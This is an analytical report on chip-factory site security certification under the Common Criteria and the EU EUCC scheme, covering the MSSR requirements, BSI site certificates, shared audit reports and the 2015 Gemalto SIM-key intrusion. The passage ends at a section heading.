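| December 2023 | Joint Interpretation Library 3.1 | Cites the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria |
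| December 2025 | EU 2 | Applies to EU certifications begun from 29 December 2025 |

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adapted its *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2020). The 2020 text was already more than three years old when the EU approved the adaptation. Two months later, the Joint Interpretation Library released version 3.1 of its own *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), so the EU scheme started with requirements based on the older version.

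The two lines also differ in how binding they are. Version 3.1 still has "trial use" status ten years after the trial began, and it is only guidance for site certification. ENISA's version 1.1 "shall apply" to smartcards and similar devices evaluated under the EU scheme.

Version 2 now applies to new EU certificates. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) adopted it for smartcards and for "hardware devices with security boxes", a category that includes payment terminals and tachographs. The Commission attributed the update of this and several other documents to changes in technology, threats, industry practice and international standards, but did not list what had changed in the site requirements. On its web page *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2024), ENISA recommends that developers fill in a checklist before an audit. The checklist, published in April 2025, matches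 a draft of version 2, so developers who rely on it should compare it with the final text. The measures and figures in version 3.1 may also differ in places from those EU evaluators now apply.

### Objectives, policies and measures

Version 3.1 begins with security management. A developer needs a security manager who reports to top management, a documented system of measures, and internal audits by people who do not audit their own work. The document then lists controls in eight groups, from asset management to business continuity.

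Each control has an objective that the developer must achieve, policies, which are the written rules the developer needs for it, and security measures that an evaluator expects to find on site. Some controls add optional examples. For the outer boundary of a site, the objective is at least two lines of defence, and the policy is a document that explains how they work together. The measures include evidence that the barrier will hold until help arrives, and one of the examples is a fence with vibration sensors.

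The "minimum" consists more of objectives than of specific measures. A developer can omit a control that does not apply to the site if it justifies the omission. If the control applies, the developer must meet its objective, but it may modify, replace or leave out the measures if it can show clear evidence that the site is still secure enough. The evaluator then examines the argument and decides whether the site meets the objective.

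An evaluator who thinks a measure is too weak can now point to the list instead of an exploitable vulnerability, and the developer has to explain why its own arrangement is as good. This makes evaluations more consistent, even for sites that claim only ALC_DVS.1, which does not itself require a justification.

The Joint Interpretation Library defines "shall" as marking measures from which no deviation is permitted, yet many of the measures that a developer may supposedly replace use it. It defines "should" as marking a preferred course that a developer can depart from by explaining why. A cautious developer will treat the "shall" measures as fixed and argue only for departing from the "should" measures, though some laboratories may accept a substitute for a "shall" measure.

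The measures draw on the shared experience of developers, evaluators and certification bodies, and were meant to be consistent with "today's standard practices". Chip makers know best how factories lose things, but they also have to pay for the required measures, and a minimum based on what the industry already does is unlikely to be much stricter than current practice.

### Why an ISO 27001 certificate is not enough

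The MSSR takes its structure from the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security management systems. Many companies hold a certificate under that standard, but the Joint Interpretation Library and ENISA both state that such a certificate is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to pass a Common Criteria evaluation.

An ISO 27001 certificate is unnecessary for site certification because developers may organise their security documents as they like. It is also insufficient because an ISO 27001 auditor checks that a company has a working process for identifying and managing the risks to its information, and the company has considerable say in which risks it accepts. A chip maker might reasonably decide that losing a handful of reject chips costs it almost nothing. An evaluator under the MSSR cannot accept that reasoning, because the people at risk are the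 later holders of the cards, and the evaluator must assume an attacker as strong as the product is claimed to withstand.

ISO 27001 also covers availability as well as confidentiality and integrity, while the MSSR covers the confidentiality and integrity of the product, and availability mainly where security systems are involved. For example, an evaluator would care about a power cut that switched off the cameras, but not one that only stopped production.

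An ISO 27001 system still saves work. The developer can submit its existing documents, including training records, incident procedures and audit reports, as part of the evidence and add a supplement for the parts of the business that handle the certified product.

### Five classes of information

The controls start from an inventory. Every asset needs an owner responsible for protecting it. Besides the chip, the assets include source code, test programs, passwords, penetration test results, rejects and scrap, and the site's own alarm and access control systems.

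The developer then has to classify its information, data and material. The classes in version 3.1 match those that evaluators use when they score attacks on a product:

| Class | Who has the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, for example through the internet |
| Restricted | The developer, and other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Sensitive | Particular teams within the developer's organisation |
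| Critical | A few individuals with a strict need to know, each bound by a personal undertaking |
| Very critical hardware design | Hardly anyone in usable form, because the design data is huge and needs specially made tools |

The last class was added for smartcards. The reasoning is that stealing a modern chip design in a useful form would take so much time and effort that somebody would probably notice, even if an insider helped. Evaluators must decide case by case whether an attack depends on such data or whether the attacker could learn the same thing another way.

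Handling rules get stricter with each class. Above "restricted", people should have access only if they need it for their work. For critical material, the developer should apply the two-person rule: two authorised people must be present for all access and every action. A dishonest employee would then have to recruit or deceive a colleague. Places where people can reach critical or very critical material are high security areas, with stronger entry controls.

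The classes depend more on how many people have the information and how tightly the developer controls it than on what it contains. If a developer calls a circuit layout critical but keeps it on a drive open to the whole engineering department, the layout is in practice sensitive at most. This is why the site visit matters to the product's own rating.

### How a leak lowers a chip's score

Evaluators score an attack by adding points for the time, skill, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it needs. If the lowest-scoring attack they can find scores high enough, the chip passes. The points for knowledge depend directly on how secret the developer's information is.

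Suppose an attacker wants to open a chip, find the wires that carry a secret key, and read them with a fine probe. To do this quickly, the attacker needs the circuit layout, which the developer classifies as critical. The points below are invented to show the arithmetic and don't come from the official smartcard tables. On this scale, an attack must score at least 30 to count as needing high attack potential.

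| Factor | Layout still secret | Layout leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 (three months) | 4 (three weeks) |
| Skill | 6 (expert) | 6 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the chip | 8 (critical) | 0 (public) |
| Access to samples | 4 (forty chips) | 2 (ten chips) |
| Equipment | 8 (custom-built) | 8 (custom-built) |
| Total | 33 | 20 |

Before the leak, the attack scores 33 and the chip withstands all attackers below high potential. Afterwards, the leaked knowledge no longer adds points, which alone lowers the score to 25. The score falls further because an attacker who knows where to look needs less time and ruins fewer chips. The chip no longer meets the requirement, even though it has not changed.

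An attacker without the layout might instead work out the circuit by examining chip after chip. If this route takes much longer and scores 31, with no points for knowledge, it is the lowest-scoring attack before the leak and so sets the chip's rating. That rating still depends on the layout being secret, because otherwise the probing attack would have scored 20 from the beginning. A chip that could withstand a 31-point attack from someone with every design document would not depend on the site to keep its design confidential, though it would still need protection against sabotage.

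A developer therefore has a reason to put its documents in a high class, because attacks that rely on them then earn more points. But it must then handle them accordingly, with two people present and in a high security area. The site's evaluators test whether it does so, and the chip's evaluators rely on their findings. If the documents leak and nobody notices, the chip's official score doesn't change. If the leak is discovered, the certification body can reassess an EU certificate and withdraw it if the chip fails.

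### The people inside

Fences don't stop employees. For them, version 3.1 relies mostly on selection, contracts and the prompt removal of access.

The developer must give access only to trustworthy people, and should first run background checks on employees, contractors and outside users. How thorough the checks are depends on local law, the class of information and the perceived risk. Examples are checking the application for gaps and forgeries, calling references and obtaining a criminal record certificate. The same requirements apply to people who transfer from another part of the company.

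These measures offer modest protection against a high-potential attacker. A criminal record certificate shows past convictions, and the person a foreign service or criminal group chooses to approach is likely to have none. Because the requirement depends on local law, two sites can both meet it and still know quite different amounts about their staff. The two-person rule and the logs have to make up for these weaknesses.

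Contracts with all staff, including students and temporary workers, must contain a confidentiality clause that outlasts the job. Staff should receive security training when they start and every year after that. The developer should analyse access records and network logs for irregular behaviour, as far as the law allows. When people leave or change jobs, the developer must withdraw their physical and electronic access without delay. In a disciplinary case, it must do so immediately and tell the security manager.

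### A wall and a clock

The outer boundary of a site needs a detection layer, which reveals an intruder, and a stop layer, which delays the intruder. A detection layer can be a fence with sensors, an infrared curtain, cameras with motion detection, a wall with vibration sensors, or a guard post staffed day and night. The stop layer can be a concrete or brick wall. Light partition walls can count if they contain a metal grid with bars thicker than 8 millimetres and gaps under 100 millimetres, or steel plate more than 3 millimetres thick. Windows need bars or burglar-resistant glass.

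The developer should show that the stop layer resists for longer than the guards or police take to react. At a hypothetical site, a fence sensor raises the alarm, a guard takes two minutes to check the cameras and call a response team, and the team takes six minutes to arrive. The reaction time is eight minutes, so the site passes if a burglar with good tools needs ten minutes to get through the brick wall.

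The burglar will look for something weaker than the wall. If a back window resists for only four minutes, the whole stop layer resists for only four minutes, and the site fails by the same margin. The developer must therefore also protect air-conditioning shafts, cable ducts and every other opening. The company could fit stronger bars or put the response team on site. With guards three minutes away and one minute for the check, the reaction time falls to four minutes, which is still not less than the window's resistance. The company would need a slightly faster response, or stronger bars as well as the on-site team.

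The order of the layers matters just as much. The ten minutes count only if the alarm goes off before the burglar starts on the wall. If the fence has no sensor and the only alarm is a motion detector inside the room, the burglar is already through the wall when it goes off. The response team is then eight minutes away, and the burglar may need two to pick up a tray of chips. The wall and the alarm might each pass an inspection, but they don't work together. The Joint Interpretation Library asks for the layers to act in a "concerted and meaningful way", and comparing the times is the best way to test that.

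The examples give thicknesses but no times, which leaves the hardest part of the calculation to the evaluator. One of them also blurs the distinction between the layers by classing a partition wall fitted with "alarm tapestry" as a stop layer, although an alarm in a wall warns the guards without slowing anyone down. Still, an evaluator can use the rule to work out which two numbers to ask for at a site like Sii's in Gdańsk.

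Where staff have only electronic access to data and handle no chips, masks or other physical forms of the product, the stop layer can be logical. A development network qualifies if it has strong access credentials and stores no product data on local drives. This is sensible for a software office, where a burglar would find no product data to steal. However, it drops the time-based measure of resistance, because no one can state how many minutes a password will delay an attacker who may already have stolen it.

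### Doors, badges and the control room

Inside the perimeter, people need a reason for access to each door, and that access must be recorded. An employee applies in writing or through an electronic system, and the responsible people, such as the employee's manager, the area's owner and the security manager, approve the request. The person who sets access rights in the system should not also issue the badges, because one dishonest clerk could then create a working badge for a stranger.

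High security areas should have strong authentication, meaning two independent factors such as a badge and a PIN or fingerprint. The system must log every entry attempt. The developer should prevent tailgating, where one person slips in behind another. If the work calls for a complete record of who was inside, the developer must install an automated mantrap, a small lobby that admits one authenticated person at a time. Visitors show an official photo identity document, wear a badge and have an escort throughout. Cleaners and other outsiders may work in security areas only under supervision, unless they go through the same checks as staff.

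Alarms and cameras should report to a security centre that operates around the clock, and the developer must protect the connections against tampering. Version 3.1 treats creating badges, changing access rights and switching the alarm system on or off as security relevant, so the developer must have these tasks audited. It does not treat watching the cameras without being able to change anything, or passing an alarm on to the company, as security relevant, which makes it easier to hire an outside monitoring firm. But the reaction time in the wall calculation starts with somebody answering the alarm, and a slow or inattentive operator could use up the whole margin. An evaluator should at least ask to see records of alarm drills before accepting the developer's reaction time.

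### Scrap and shipments

The developer must destroy reject chips and whatever else it no longer needs, and should be able to trace every piece. In a typical process, a rolling mill shreds wafers and chips until it has cut each edge of every chip three times. Workers put masks through the mill too, or etch the pattern off. Cameras record the destruction. The developer must reduce paper to strips no larger than 0.78 by 11 millimetres, and memory sticks and solid-state drives to fragments of at most one square millimetre.

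Recording what is shredded matters as much as the shredding. If a factory puts 500 dies on a wafer and sells 480, it must be able to show that the other 20 were destroyed. Without that count, an employee could steal two rejects without being detected.

Inside a secured area, the developer only has to log the movement of material. Between secured areas, it must protect product parts against theft and tampering in a way that lets the recipient detect either. The sender should give the recipient the number of boxes and pieces, the seal numbers, the route and schedule, the driver's name and the licence plate, and should encrypt this information because a hijacker could use it. The recipient must check the shipment without delay and confirm its condition.

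Version 3.1 describes a well-run road transport. Workers pack the parts in boxes with unpredictable seal numbers and load them into a van with a locked cargo area. The van carries nothing else and goes straight to its destination. Two people stay with it throughout, and satellite positioning tracks it. On a flight, the cargo may travel unattended if it is locked in the aircraft.

A chip can be exempt from transport security if it already protects itself. For example, a finished chip might not work until the recipient authenticates to it, so a thief would gain little by stealing it. The recipient must still be able to establish beyond doubt where the shipment came from, since an attacker could otherwise substitute fakes.

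The developer should also be able to detect changes to data during electronic transfers, using a checksum, a hash value or a digital signature. A checksum catches accidental errors, but an attacker who alters a file can also replace the hash value sent with it so that the two match. Of the three, only the signature reliably detects deliberate changes, provided that the signing key is safe. In the earlier example of layout data on an unencrypted disk, an explicit rule would now require both the design centre and the mask shop to protect confidential parts during transfer, though they would still have to agree on how.

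### Networks and the people who run them

Version 3.1's examples for confidential files include end-to-end encryption in transit and storage in encrypted form, in a secure container or on a separated network. If a machine has no connection to the internet, an attacker there cannot reach it. The access control system should preferably run on its own network, so that someone who breaks into the office computers cannot open the doors.

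One outdated example equates a 2012 German requirement for at least 80 bits of entropy with a 256-bit symmetric key, which is vastly stronger. The examples are not mandatory, but an evaluator who used this one as a benchmark could accept encryption that is much too weak.

The developer must ban unauthorised software and should separate development, test and operational systems. It should also separate duties, so that the person who starts an action is not the one who approves it, and consider whether two people could collude. If a team is too small to separate duties practically, the developer can use monitoring and supervision instead.

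Administrators are hard to guard against because someone who can read every file on a server can often erase the record of having done so. The MSSR therefore calls for keeping logs where administrators cannot alter them. Changes to processing systems should also need management approval and leave an audit log. Such logs don't prevent an administrator from copying a design, but they give the security manager a chance to detect it, which may deter theft.

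### Working from home

Remote work removes most of the protection the other controls provide. An engineer's home has no physical detection or stop layer, no mantrap and no guards eight minutes away. Nobody can enforce the rule against cameras there, and a second authorised person is unlikely to be present. Only the logical stop layer remains, meaning strong credentials and no product data on the laptop. It protects against a burglar who takes the laptop but does little against someone who watches the screen or threatens the engineer.

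The Joint Interpretation Library distinguishes teleworking, which is remote work from a fixed location outside the developer's premises, such as a home, from mobile computing, which takes place in uncontrolled surroundings, such as a train. Version 3.1 permits remote work with sensitive information under set conditions but forbids it with critical information. The ban follows from the requirement that critical material be handled by two people in a high security area, since a home office can provide neither.

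However, paragraph 330 of the same version still bans remote work with sensitive information. Another rule limits laptops, phones and data carriers that staff take off site to activities "not directly associated" with the product, and requires management to authorise even those. An engineer who writes chip software at home on a company laptop would break this rule, regardless of what the teleworking conditions allow.

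The conflict affects ordinary software offices most, since much source code is likely to be sensitive but not critical. A developer could read the conditions for remote work as the more specific rule and follow them. It could also argue that the ban is a measure it may replace with justification, and that a locked-down laptop, strong authentication and no local data achieve the objective. An evaluator who takes "shall" literally could reject both arguments. Two laboratories might therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same home-working policy, the kind of disagreement the MSSR was meant to end.

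It is unclear whether version 2 resolves this. Neither the European Commission's regulation adopting it nor ENISA's published description mentions remote work. A company that lets engineers handle sensitive code at home should settle this with its laboratory and certification body before the audit, because moving the work back on site afterwards would be slow and the evaluators would have to check the new arrangement too.

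## Sharing site audits across Europe, 2008 to 2026

The MSSR gave evaluators across Europe a common definition of a secure site, but it did not require a certification body in Paris to accept a German laboratory's findings about a factory in Taiwan. The national bodies had to agree on that among themselves. They came to rely on the public site certificate introduced by the 2007 procedure and on a confidential audit report that laboratories could share with one another. The EU's EUCC scheme keeps the report but has no site certificate, so a factory that makes only parts of other companies' products has to seek its own certificate outside the scheme.

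### Germany's list of certified sites

BSI turned the 2007 procedure into national rules in a document called AIS 47. Version 1.1 is dated 4 December 2013, according to *Verzeichnisse* (2020), BSI's directory of its rules. The index in BSI's *Notes on Application and Interpretation (AIS)* lists the templates BSI attached for the laboratory's report, with one part for the site security target and another for the life-cycle requirements. The fixed format makes a report easier for another evaluator to use.

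The operator of a site normally applies for the certificate, according to BSI's *Anforderungen an Antragsteller zur IT-Sicherheitszertifizierung von Produkten, Schutzprofilen und Standorten* (2018). BSI can refuse certification in the public interest, for instance if it would conflict with German security policy. BSI considers the public interest before it accepts an application and again before it issues a certificate.

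By March 2020 site certification was routine. BSI's *Deutsche IT-Sicherheitszertifikate* (2020) lists 39 site certificates, 24 of them for sites in Asia.

| Location | Certificates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 9 | TSMC, UMC, Amkor |
| Germany | 5 | A mask shop in Dresden, Bundesdruckerei |
| Netherlands | 4 | NXP in Nijmegen and Eindhoven |
| Singapore | 4 | GlobalFoundries, UMC, ASE |
| China | 3 | Plants in Nanjing, Xiamen and Shanghai |
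| South Korea | 3 | Samsung, Hana Micron, ASE |
| Thailand | 2 | NXP in Bangkok, Linxens in Ayutthaya |
| Austria, Belgium, France, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Malaysia, Poland, Switzerland | 1 each | NXP in Bangalore, HID Global in Galway |

NXP companies applied for nine of the certificates, all for their own sites. Most of the Taiwanese and Singaporean plants belong to contractors that make, test or package chips for other companies, the kind of shared site that the 2007 procedure was meant to help. None of the sites is in the Americas, probably because European smartcard makers have their chips made elsewhere.

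One certificate can cover several buildings or factories. ASE's certificate for Kaohsiung covers six buildings, and Samsung's covers four factories at Giheung and Hwaseong. A company other than the site's operator can also apply. T-Systems, one of the laboratories that BSI licenses, applied for the certificate for NedCard's plant in Wijchen. Since the sponsor and the evaluator must be different organisations, another laboratory presumably inspected that plant.

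### European evaluators in Asian factories

Evaluators from Germany or Austria almost certainly judged all 24 Asian sites. BSI relies on laboratories it has licensed, and in March 2020 it listed eight, seven in Germany and one in Graz, Austria. If each certificate needs a fresh evaluation every two years, these laboratories were completing about one Asian evaluation a month.

Two later BSI certificates, *United Microelectronics Corporation Headquarters and Fab12A* (2025) and *GlobalFoundries Singapore Pte. Ltd* (2024), name TÜV Informationstechnik in Essen as the laboratory that evaluated the sites. Both companies met the same five components as Sii's office in Gdańsk, as well as the delivery requirement, ALC_DEL.1, which completes the set of life-cycle components for EAL6.

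The services listed in a certificate show what the evaluators had to cover. UMC's certificate covers processing wafer data, producing and testing wafers, and destroying scrap at facilities in Hsinchu and Tainan, so the evaluators had to follow a customer's design from its arrival as data to the destruction of the scrap. The GlobalFoundries certificate in Singapore covers three whole factories and two floors of a fourth, Fab2, where the company processes mask data and analyses failed chips. Evaluators have good reason to look closely at a failure analysis laboratory, because it has the equipment and skills for opening chips, which an attacker also needs.

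BSI has a separate rule, AIS 1, for the site visit itself. Version 14 has been in force since October 2017, and its annexes are the MSSR and a checklist for applying them. The index in BSI's notes mentions publications from September 2024 but still lists version 1.1 of the MSSR, marked for trial use, and a checklist written for draft 0.96. The Joint Interpretation Library had by then reached version 3.1 of the MSSR. Laboratories may well work from newer texts, but an evaluator who followed the index would use a checklist several versions out of date.

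BSI certified three sites in mainland China, so it evidently saw no conflict with German security policy at the time. The evaluation covers measures such as barriers, staff checks and data handling, but not whether a government could compel the operator to hand over a customer's design. The operator's own security measures would offer little protection if one did.

### How long a certificate lasts

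Every site certificate on the 2020 list ran for two years. The same list shows that BSI normally gives a protection profile ten years. A factory's staff, locks and subcontractors change all the time, whereas a protection profile is a fixed document. France appears to certify sites on a similar schedule, since ANSSI certified Sii's office in Gdańsk in 2019, 2021 and 2023.

Assurance maintenance, the lighter process for minor changes, updates a certificate without extending its validity. BSI certified a Giesecke+Devrient data centre in Neustadt bei Coburg in March 2018 and issued a maintenance certificate in January 2019, but both certificates expired on 15 March 2020.

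Bigger changes need a new certificate. Siliconware, a Taiwanese chip packager, had a certificate for its Zhong Ke and Hsinchu facilities that was valid until June 2020. In December 2019 BSI issued another, which named two Hsinchu facilities. GlobalFoundries also used new certificates to extend the certified scope of its Singapore plant. The 2018 certificate covered Fab2 and Fab7, a later one from BSI added Fab7G, and the December 2024 certificate added Fab7H. The certificates immediately before and after Fab7H was added both gave the number of manufacturing buildings on the site as four, so one building was apparently outside the scope until the company wanted it included.

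More recent certificates no longer run for exactly two years from the date of issue. UMC's runs for almost 26 months, from 19 March 2025 to 10 May 2027, while GlobalFoundries' ran for only 14 months and expired on 9 February 2026. The most likely explanation is that BSI counts from the end of the previous certificate. If so, UMC renewed about two months early without losing any time, and adding a building did not extend GlobalFoundries' certificate.

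Because the certificates are valid for only a short time, a chip maker has to constantly track when other companies' certificates expire. If a chip passes through five sites and each certificate lasts two years, one expires about every five months. A site whose certificate lapses before the chip's evaluation ends may have to be inspected again.

The German programme seems to have stayed about the same size. BSI numbers its site certificates in one series, which rose from 98 in March 2018 to 148 in December 2019 and 304 in March 2025, or about 29 numbers a year in both periods. Not every number leads to a certificate, but the steady pace suggests that around forty certificates are in force at any time, much as in 2020.

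### A working agreement between four schemes

A German site certificate had no formal force outside Germany. European authorities recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates under the SOGIS agreement, whose current version was signed by authorities from eight countries in April 2010. According to BSI's 2020 list, the agreement covers product certificates up to EAL4, certificates up to EAL7 for smartcards and similar devices if the issuing body has qualified for that field, and certificates for protection profiles. BSI's description does not include site certificates.

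As a result, if a German laboratory evaluated a chip made in Hsinchu, France recognised the chip's certificate and, with it, the German evaluators' conclusions about the factory. But if a French laboratory then evaluated a different chip from the same factory, the agreement did not entitle it to use the German findings.

TrustCB, a private certification body in the Netherlands, says in *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?* that site certification was never formally part of the SOGIS scheme, which fits BSI's description. It says the Dutch, French, German and Spanish schemes got round this for more than a decade with a working agreement to accept one another's Site Technical Audit Reports (STARs) in their own product evaluations. Developers called this the "SOGIS-MRA site certification agreement", although it was outside the SOGIS agreement and concerned audit reports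 more than certificates.

The arrangement suited everyone as long as the four authorities trusted one another's laboratories. But no treaty required an authority to accept a report, and if one had declined, the developer who had paid for the audit would have had no rule to appeal to.

### What the audit report contains

Certification bodies were sharing site audits before they had a common format for the reports. SOGIS's *Site Technical Audit Report template* (2018) was meant to make site audit reports uniform across all the SOGIS certification bodies. A laboratory writes a Site Technical Audit Report (STAR) after auditing a site, whether for a site certificate, for a product evaluation or as part of a regular cycle of visits for one developer's range of products. A site can therefore have a reusable audit report without ever having held a site certificate.

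The opening pages record the date and context of the audit, the requirements and attack potential it covered, the evaluators and certifiers, the main people they met, and whether the certification body has validated the result. SOGIS's example of an audit level includes AVA_VAN.5, which is useful because a site security target can pass without stating any attack potential.

The next part describes the site by its services, such as making masks or testing wafers. For each service, the laboratory lists the inputs and outputs, including files, masks and wafers, and any connections to other places that the service depends on. It also notes which areas of the site are involved, so that later readers can tell whether the physical layout has changed. The laboratory must state the confidentiality class it assessed the site for and how the site protects its assets.

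The results follow, with a verdict for each life-cycle requirement, the phases of a product's life that the site can serve, the developer's documents and tools, and any earlier results that the laboratory reused. The laboratory also lists faults and remarks that matter for reuse and marks each as open or closed. It must justify any departure from the MSSR and specify any checks that the next laboratory must make before relying on the audit.

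SOGIS marks the audit report "commercial in confidence". Only the site's developer or sponsor, the laboratories and the certification bodies may receive it, and only if they need to know its contents. These limits address an old objection to sharing audit results, that competitors' evaluators might learn too much about a factory. They also prevent card buyers from reading the report.

Suppose a laboratory in Essen audits a wafer-testing plant in Taiwan, and a year later a French laboratory evaluates a chip tested there. The French evaluators read in the STAR that the Essen laboratory assessed the plant for material up to the "sensitive" class, and that the plant had just changed its courier. One mandatory check, which takes an afternoon, is to confirm that the new courier uses sealed boxes. But the chip's test programs belong to the "critical" class, so the audit does not cover the protection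 they need. The French laboratory has to examine that part itself or ask for a new audit, but without the STAR it would have had to inspect everything.

The weak point is that the second laboratory relies on the first to anticipate what needs checking. It receives the verdicts, a summary and a reference to the full report, but not the report itself, and the mandatory checks are those the first laboratory thought to include. If the Essen evaluators missed an unguarded loading bay, the French evaluators would have no reason to look for it.

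SOGIS requires a STAR even for a certified site, although the STAR overlaps with the site security target. To avoid repetition, the laboratory may refer to the security target or the certification report in any section where either already contains the information.

| Document | Author | Readers | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site security target | The site's operator | Often the public, in a shortened version | Defines the site and what it claims |
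| Site certification report | Certification body | Often the public | Confirms the claims and sets conditions |
| STAR | Laboratory | Laboratories, certification bodies and the site's developer or sponsor | Lets other evaluators reuse the audit |

The security target describes what the operator claims before the audit, so it cannot contain the audit's findings. An open fault, for example, would appear in the STAR instead.

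### No site certificate under the EUCC

The 2024 EUCC regulation covers the certification of products but does not define a separate certificate for sites. According to TrustCB, many developers feared that this would end the working agreement between the four schemes.

Audits can be shared without a site certificate, because a product evaluation can also produce a STAR. Contractors such as mask shops and packaging plants would lose the most without site certificates. They have no finished product to submit for certification, so they would have to wait for a customer's evaluation to bring in the auditors. The audit would then follow the customer's timetable and scope, and the contractor would have nothing public to show the next customer.

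ENISA officially supports reusing site audits. Its *Star Methodology* (2025) explains that a site's security measures often apply to other products, including those of other developers, and that the STAR is meant to let laboratories and certification bodies reuse the results. ENISA published a report template, which it recommends but does not require, in April 2025 and the final methodology on 16 December 2025.

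TrustCB offers the missing certificate through a private scheme built on the Dutch site-audit framework. It accepts any site that helps design, make or maintain chips, operating systems or applications intended for evaluation under the Common Criteria or the EUCC. Its examples include chip factories, software offices, personalisation centres and data centres. A data centre that serves no such product would seem to fall outside the scheme. Laboratories licensed by TrustCB do the audits, and each audit produces a STAR.

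TrustCB has also published terms for reusing other bodies' work, titled *Results reuse from 3rd party Certification Bodies*. It considers whether the methods are compatible, whether the issuing body is accredited, and whether that body has recognised technical competence in the field. The terms apply to chip certificates as well as STARs, in all the schemes TrustCB runs. They are reasonable, and under them TrustCB decides whether to accept each request. If every certification body set its own terms, a factory could have its report accepted in one country and refused in another.

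The claim that little will change comes from TrustCB, which sells the certificates and presents itself as the company that solved the problem. TrustCB reports that it held talks with the national schemes, found "clear alignment", and expects the old agreement to continue under the EUCC. It does not quote any of the other authorities or cite a signed text. In this account, TrustCB calls the new scheme "ready for recognition" by others, but in its description of the scheme it claims that alignment with the EUCC "ensures" that other schemes will recognise its STARs as reusable, which a private company cannot ensure.

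The public record partly supports TrustCB. The German and French authorities kept certifying sites after the EU adopted the EUCC. BSI certified UMC's Taiwanese factories in March 2025, more than a year after the adoption, with a certificate valid until May 2027, and ANSSI issued rules for certifying sites that same year. ENISA's methodology also assumes that reports will pass between laboratories and certification bodies. But none of this commits one authority to accept another's STAR. That part of the old arrangement still rests on TrustCB's word and the habits of the people involved. The authorities have an obvious interest in keeping it, since their laboratories would otherwise have to repeat one another's site visits.

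### Certifying a whole organisation

A site certificate covers a site only for its role in making products, but EU law may soon allow certificates for an organisation's own security. On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the legal basis for EU certification schemes such as the EUCC. According to the Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the proposal would let the EU develop a scheme for the "cyber posture of entities", starting with organisations covered by the NIS 2 Directive, which sets security duties for operators of critical infrastructure and certain other companies.

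The purpose is to reduce paperwork by letting an organisation subject to several EU cybersecurity laws use one certificate to help show that it complies with them. Certification would stay voluntary. The Council received the proposal on 21 January 2026, and it becomes law only if both the Council and the European Parliament adopt it. Even then, it would only permit such a scheme, and somebody would still have to write the requirements. The Commission describes the existing certification framework as "stalled", so a quick result seems unlikely.

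A posture certificate might also be a weaker guarantee than a site certificate at ALC_DVS.2. Under NIS 2, an organisation's security measures are based on the risks it faces. Depending on how the EU writes the scheme, the certificate could resemble an ISO 27001 certificate more than an evaluation against a stated level of attacker. But it would cover parts of a company that site evaluators ignore because those parts have no connection with a certified product.

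The proposal also addresses the risk that evaluators at the Chinese plants could not resolve. The European Commission wants a procedure for identifying countries that pose cybersecurity concerns, and measures to reduce the EU's dependence on suppliers based in or controlled from those countries. It calls these risks non-technical. A chip plant in such a country could have good physical security, careful staff and a valid site certificate, and still count as a high-risk supplier because of who controls it.

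## Break-ins and undetected flaws at chip makers, 2010 to 2025

Four incidents at large makers of chips and smartcards became public between 2015 and 2025 and provide a rough test of site certification. Published certificates often show whether evaluators had approved some of the company's sites at the time, but seldom whether the attackers went through an approved site, because a certificate may cover only one floor or a locked cage.

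### SIM keys intercepted on the way to the operators

On 19 February 2015, The Intercept (2015) published documents leaked by Edward Snowden. They describe how GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, broke into Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, with help from the NSA, its American counterpart. Each SIM card holds a secret key, and the phone operator keeps a copy. The encryption between phone and network depends on that key, so anyone who has it can decrypt the owner's calls, including calls recorded earlier.

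Gemalto wrote the keys into the cards at its personalisation centres and then sent each operator a file with the keys for the whole batch. Some suppliers sent such key files by email or FTP with weak encryption or none. To get key files, GCHQ analysts searched the emails of people at SIM makers and phone operators for technical terms, scored more than 150 addresses by how often the terms appeared, and concentrated on the highest-scoring ones. In one two-week trial in the winter of 2009 to 2010, GCHQ read the mail of 130 people and obtained nearly 8,000 keys. In another trial, it obtained 85,000 keys from six addresses. GCHQ also claimed in a slide that it had planted malware on several Gemalto computers and believed it had the company's "entire network".

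Gemalto (2015) responded six days after the report. It said it had noticed two sophisticated intrusions in 2010 but had not known who was responsible. In June somebody was spying on the office network of a French site, and in July somebody sent a mobile operator fake Gemalto emails with a malicious attachment. Gemalto now thought that an NSA and GCHQ operation "probably happened". It said the intruders had reached only office networks, where it kept no SIM keys, and that by 2010 it used a secure transfer system with almost all customers.

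Part of Gemalto's defence rests on the leaked documents. It had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators listed, including the Somali one that lost 300,000 keys, and SIM suppliers accounted for only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges in one of the tables. Most of the stolen keys therefore probably leaked elsewhere. Gemalto's assurance about its internal networks is weaker. In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015), Ronald Prins, co-founder of the security firm Fox-IT, said that nobody could do a true forensic investigation of such a complex environment in the time Gemalto took. The cryptographer Matthew Green also rejected Gemalto's claim that stolen keys would be useless on 3G and 4G networks.

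Gemalto added that third parties regularly audited and certified its infrastructure. For example, the mobile industry's own site scheme, which is separate from the Common Criteria, recertified Gemalto's plant in Montgomeryville, Pennsylvania, in February 2009, according to SecureIDNews' *Gemalto facility receives certification* (2009). Under that scheme, according to GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (2023), specialist auditors spend several days at a plant, usually in a single visit, and use document reviews, interviews and tests to check that it protects the phone operators' interests.

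Gemalto's development security had also passed Common Criteria evaluation at about the time GCHQ was reading Gemalto employees' mail. ANSSI (2010) certified a Gemalto smartcard with ALC_DVS.2 and AVA_VAN.5, and ANSSI (2011) did the same for a Gemalto smartcard platform, so evaluators had judged the company's measures sufficient against strong attackers. However, neither product was a SIM card, and it is unclear whether the evaluations covered the French office network that the intruders entered.

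A better site audit would probably not have protected the keys, because GCHQ exploited the handover from the personalisation centre to the phone operator, which comes after every handover that splicing covers.

### Two years inside NXP

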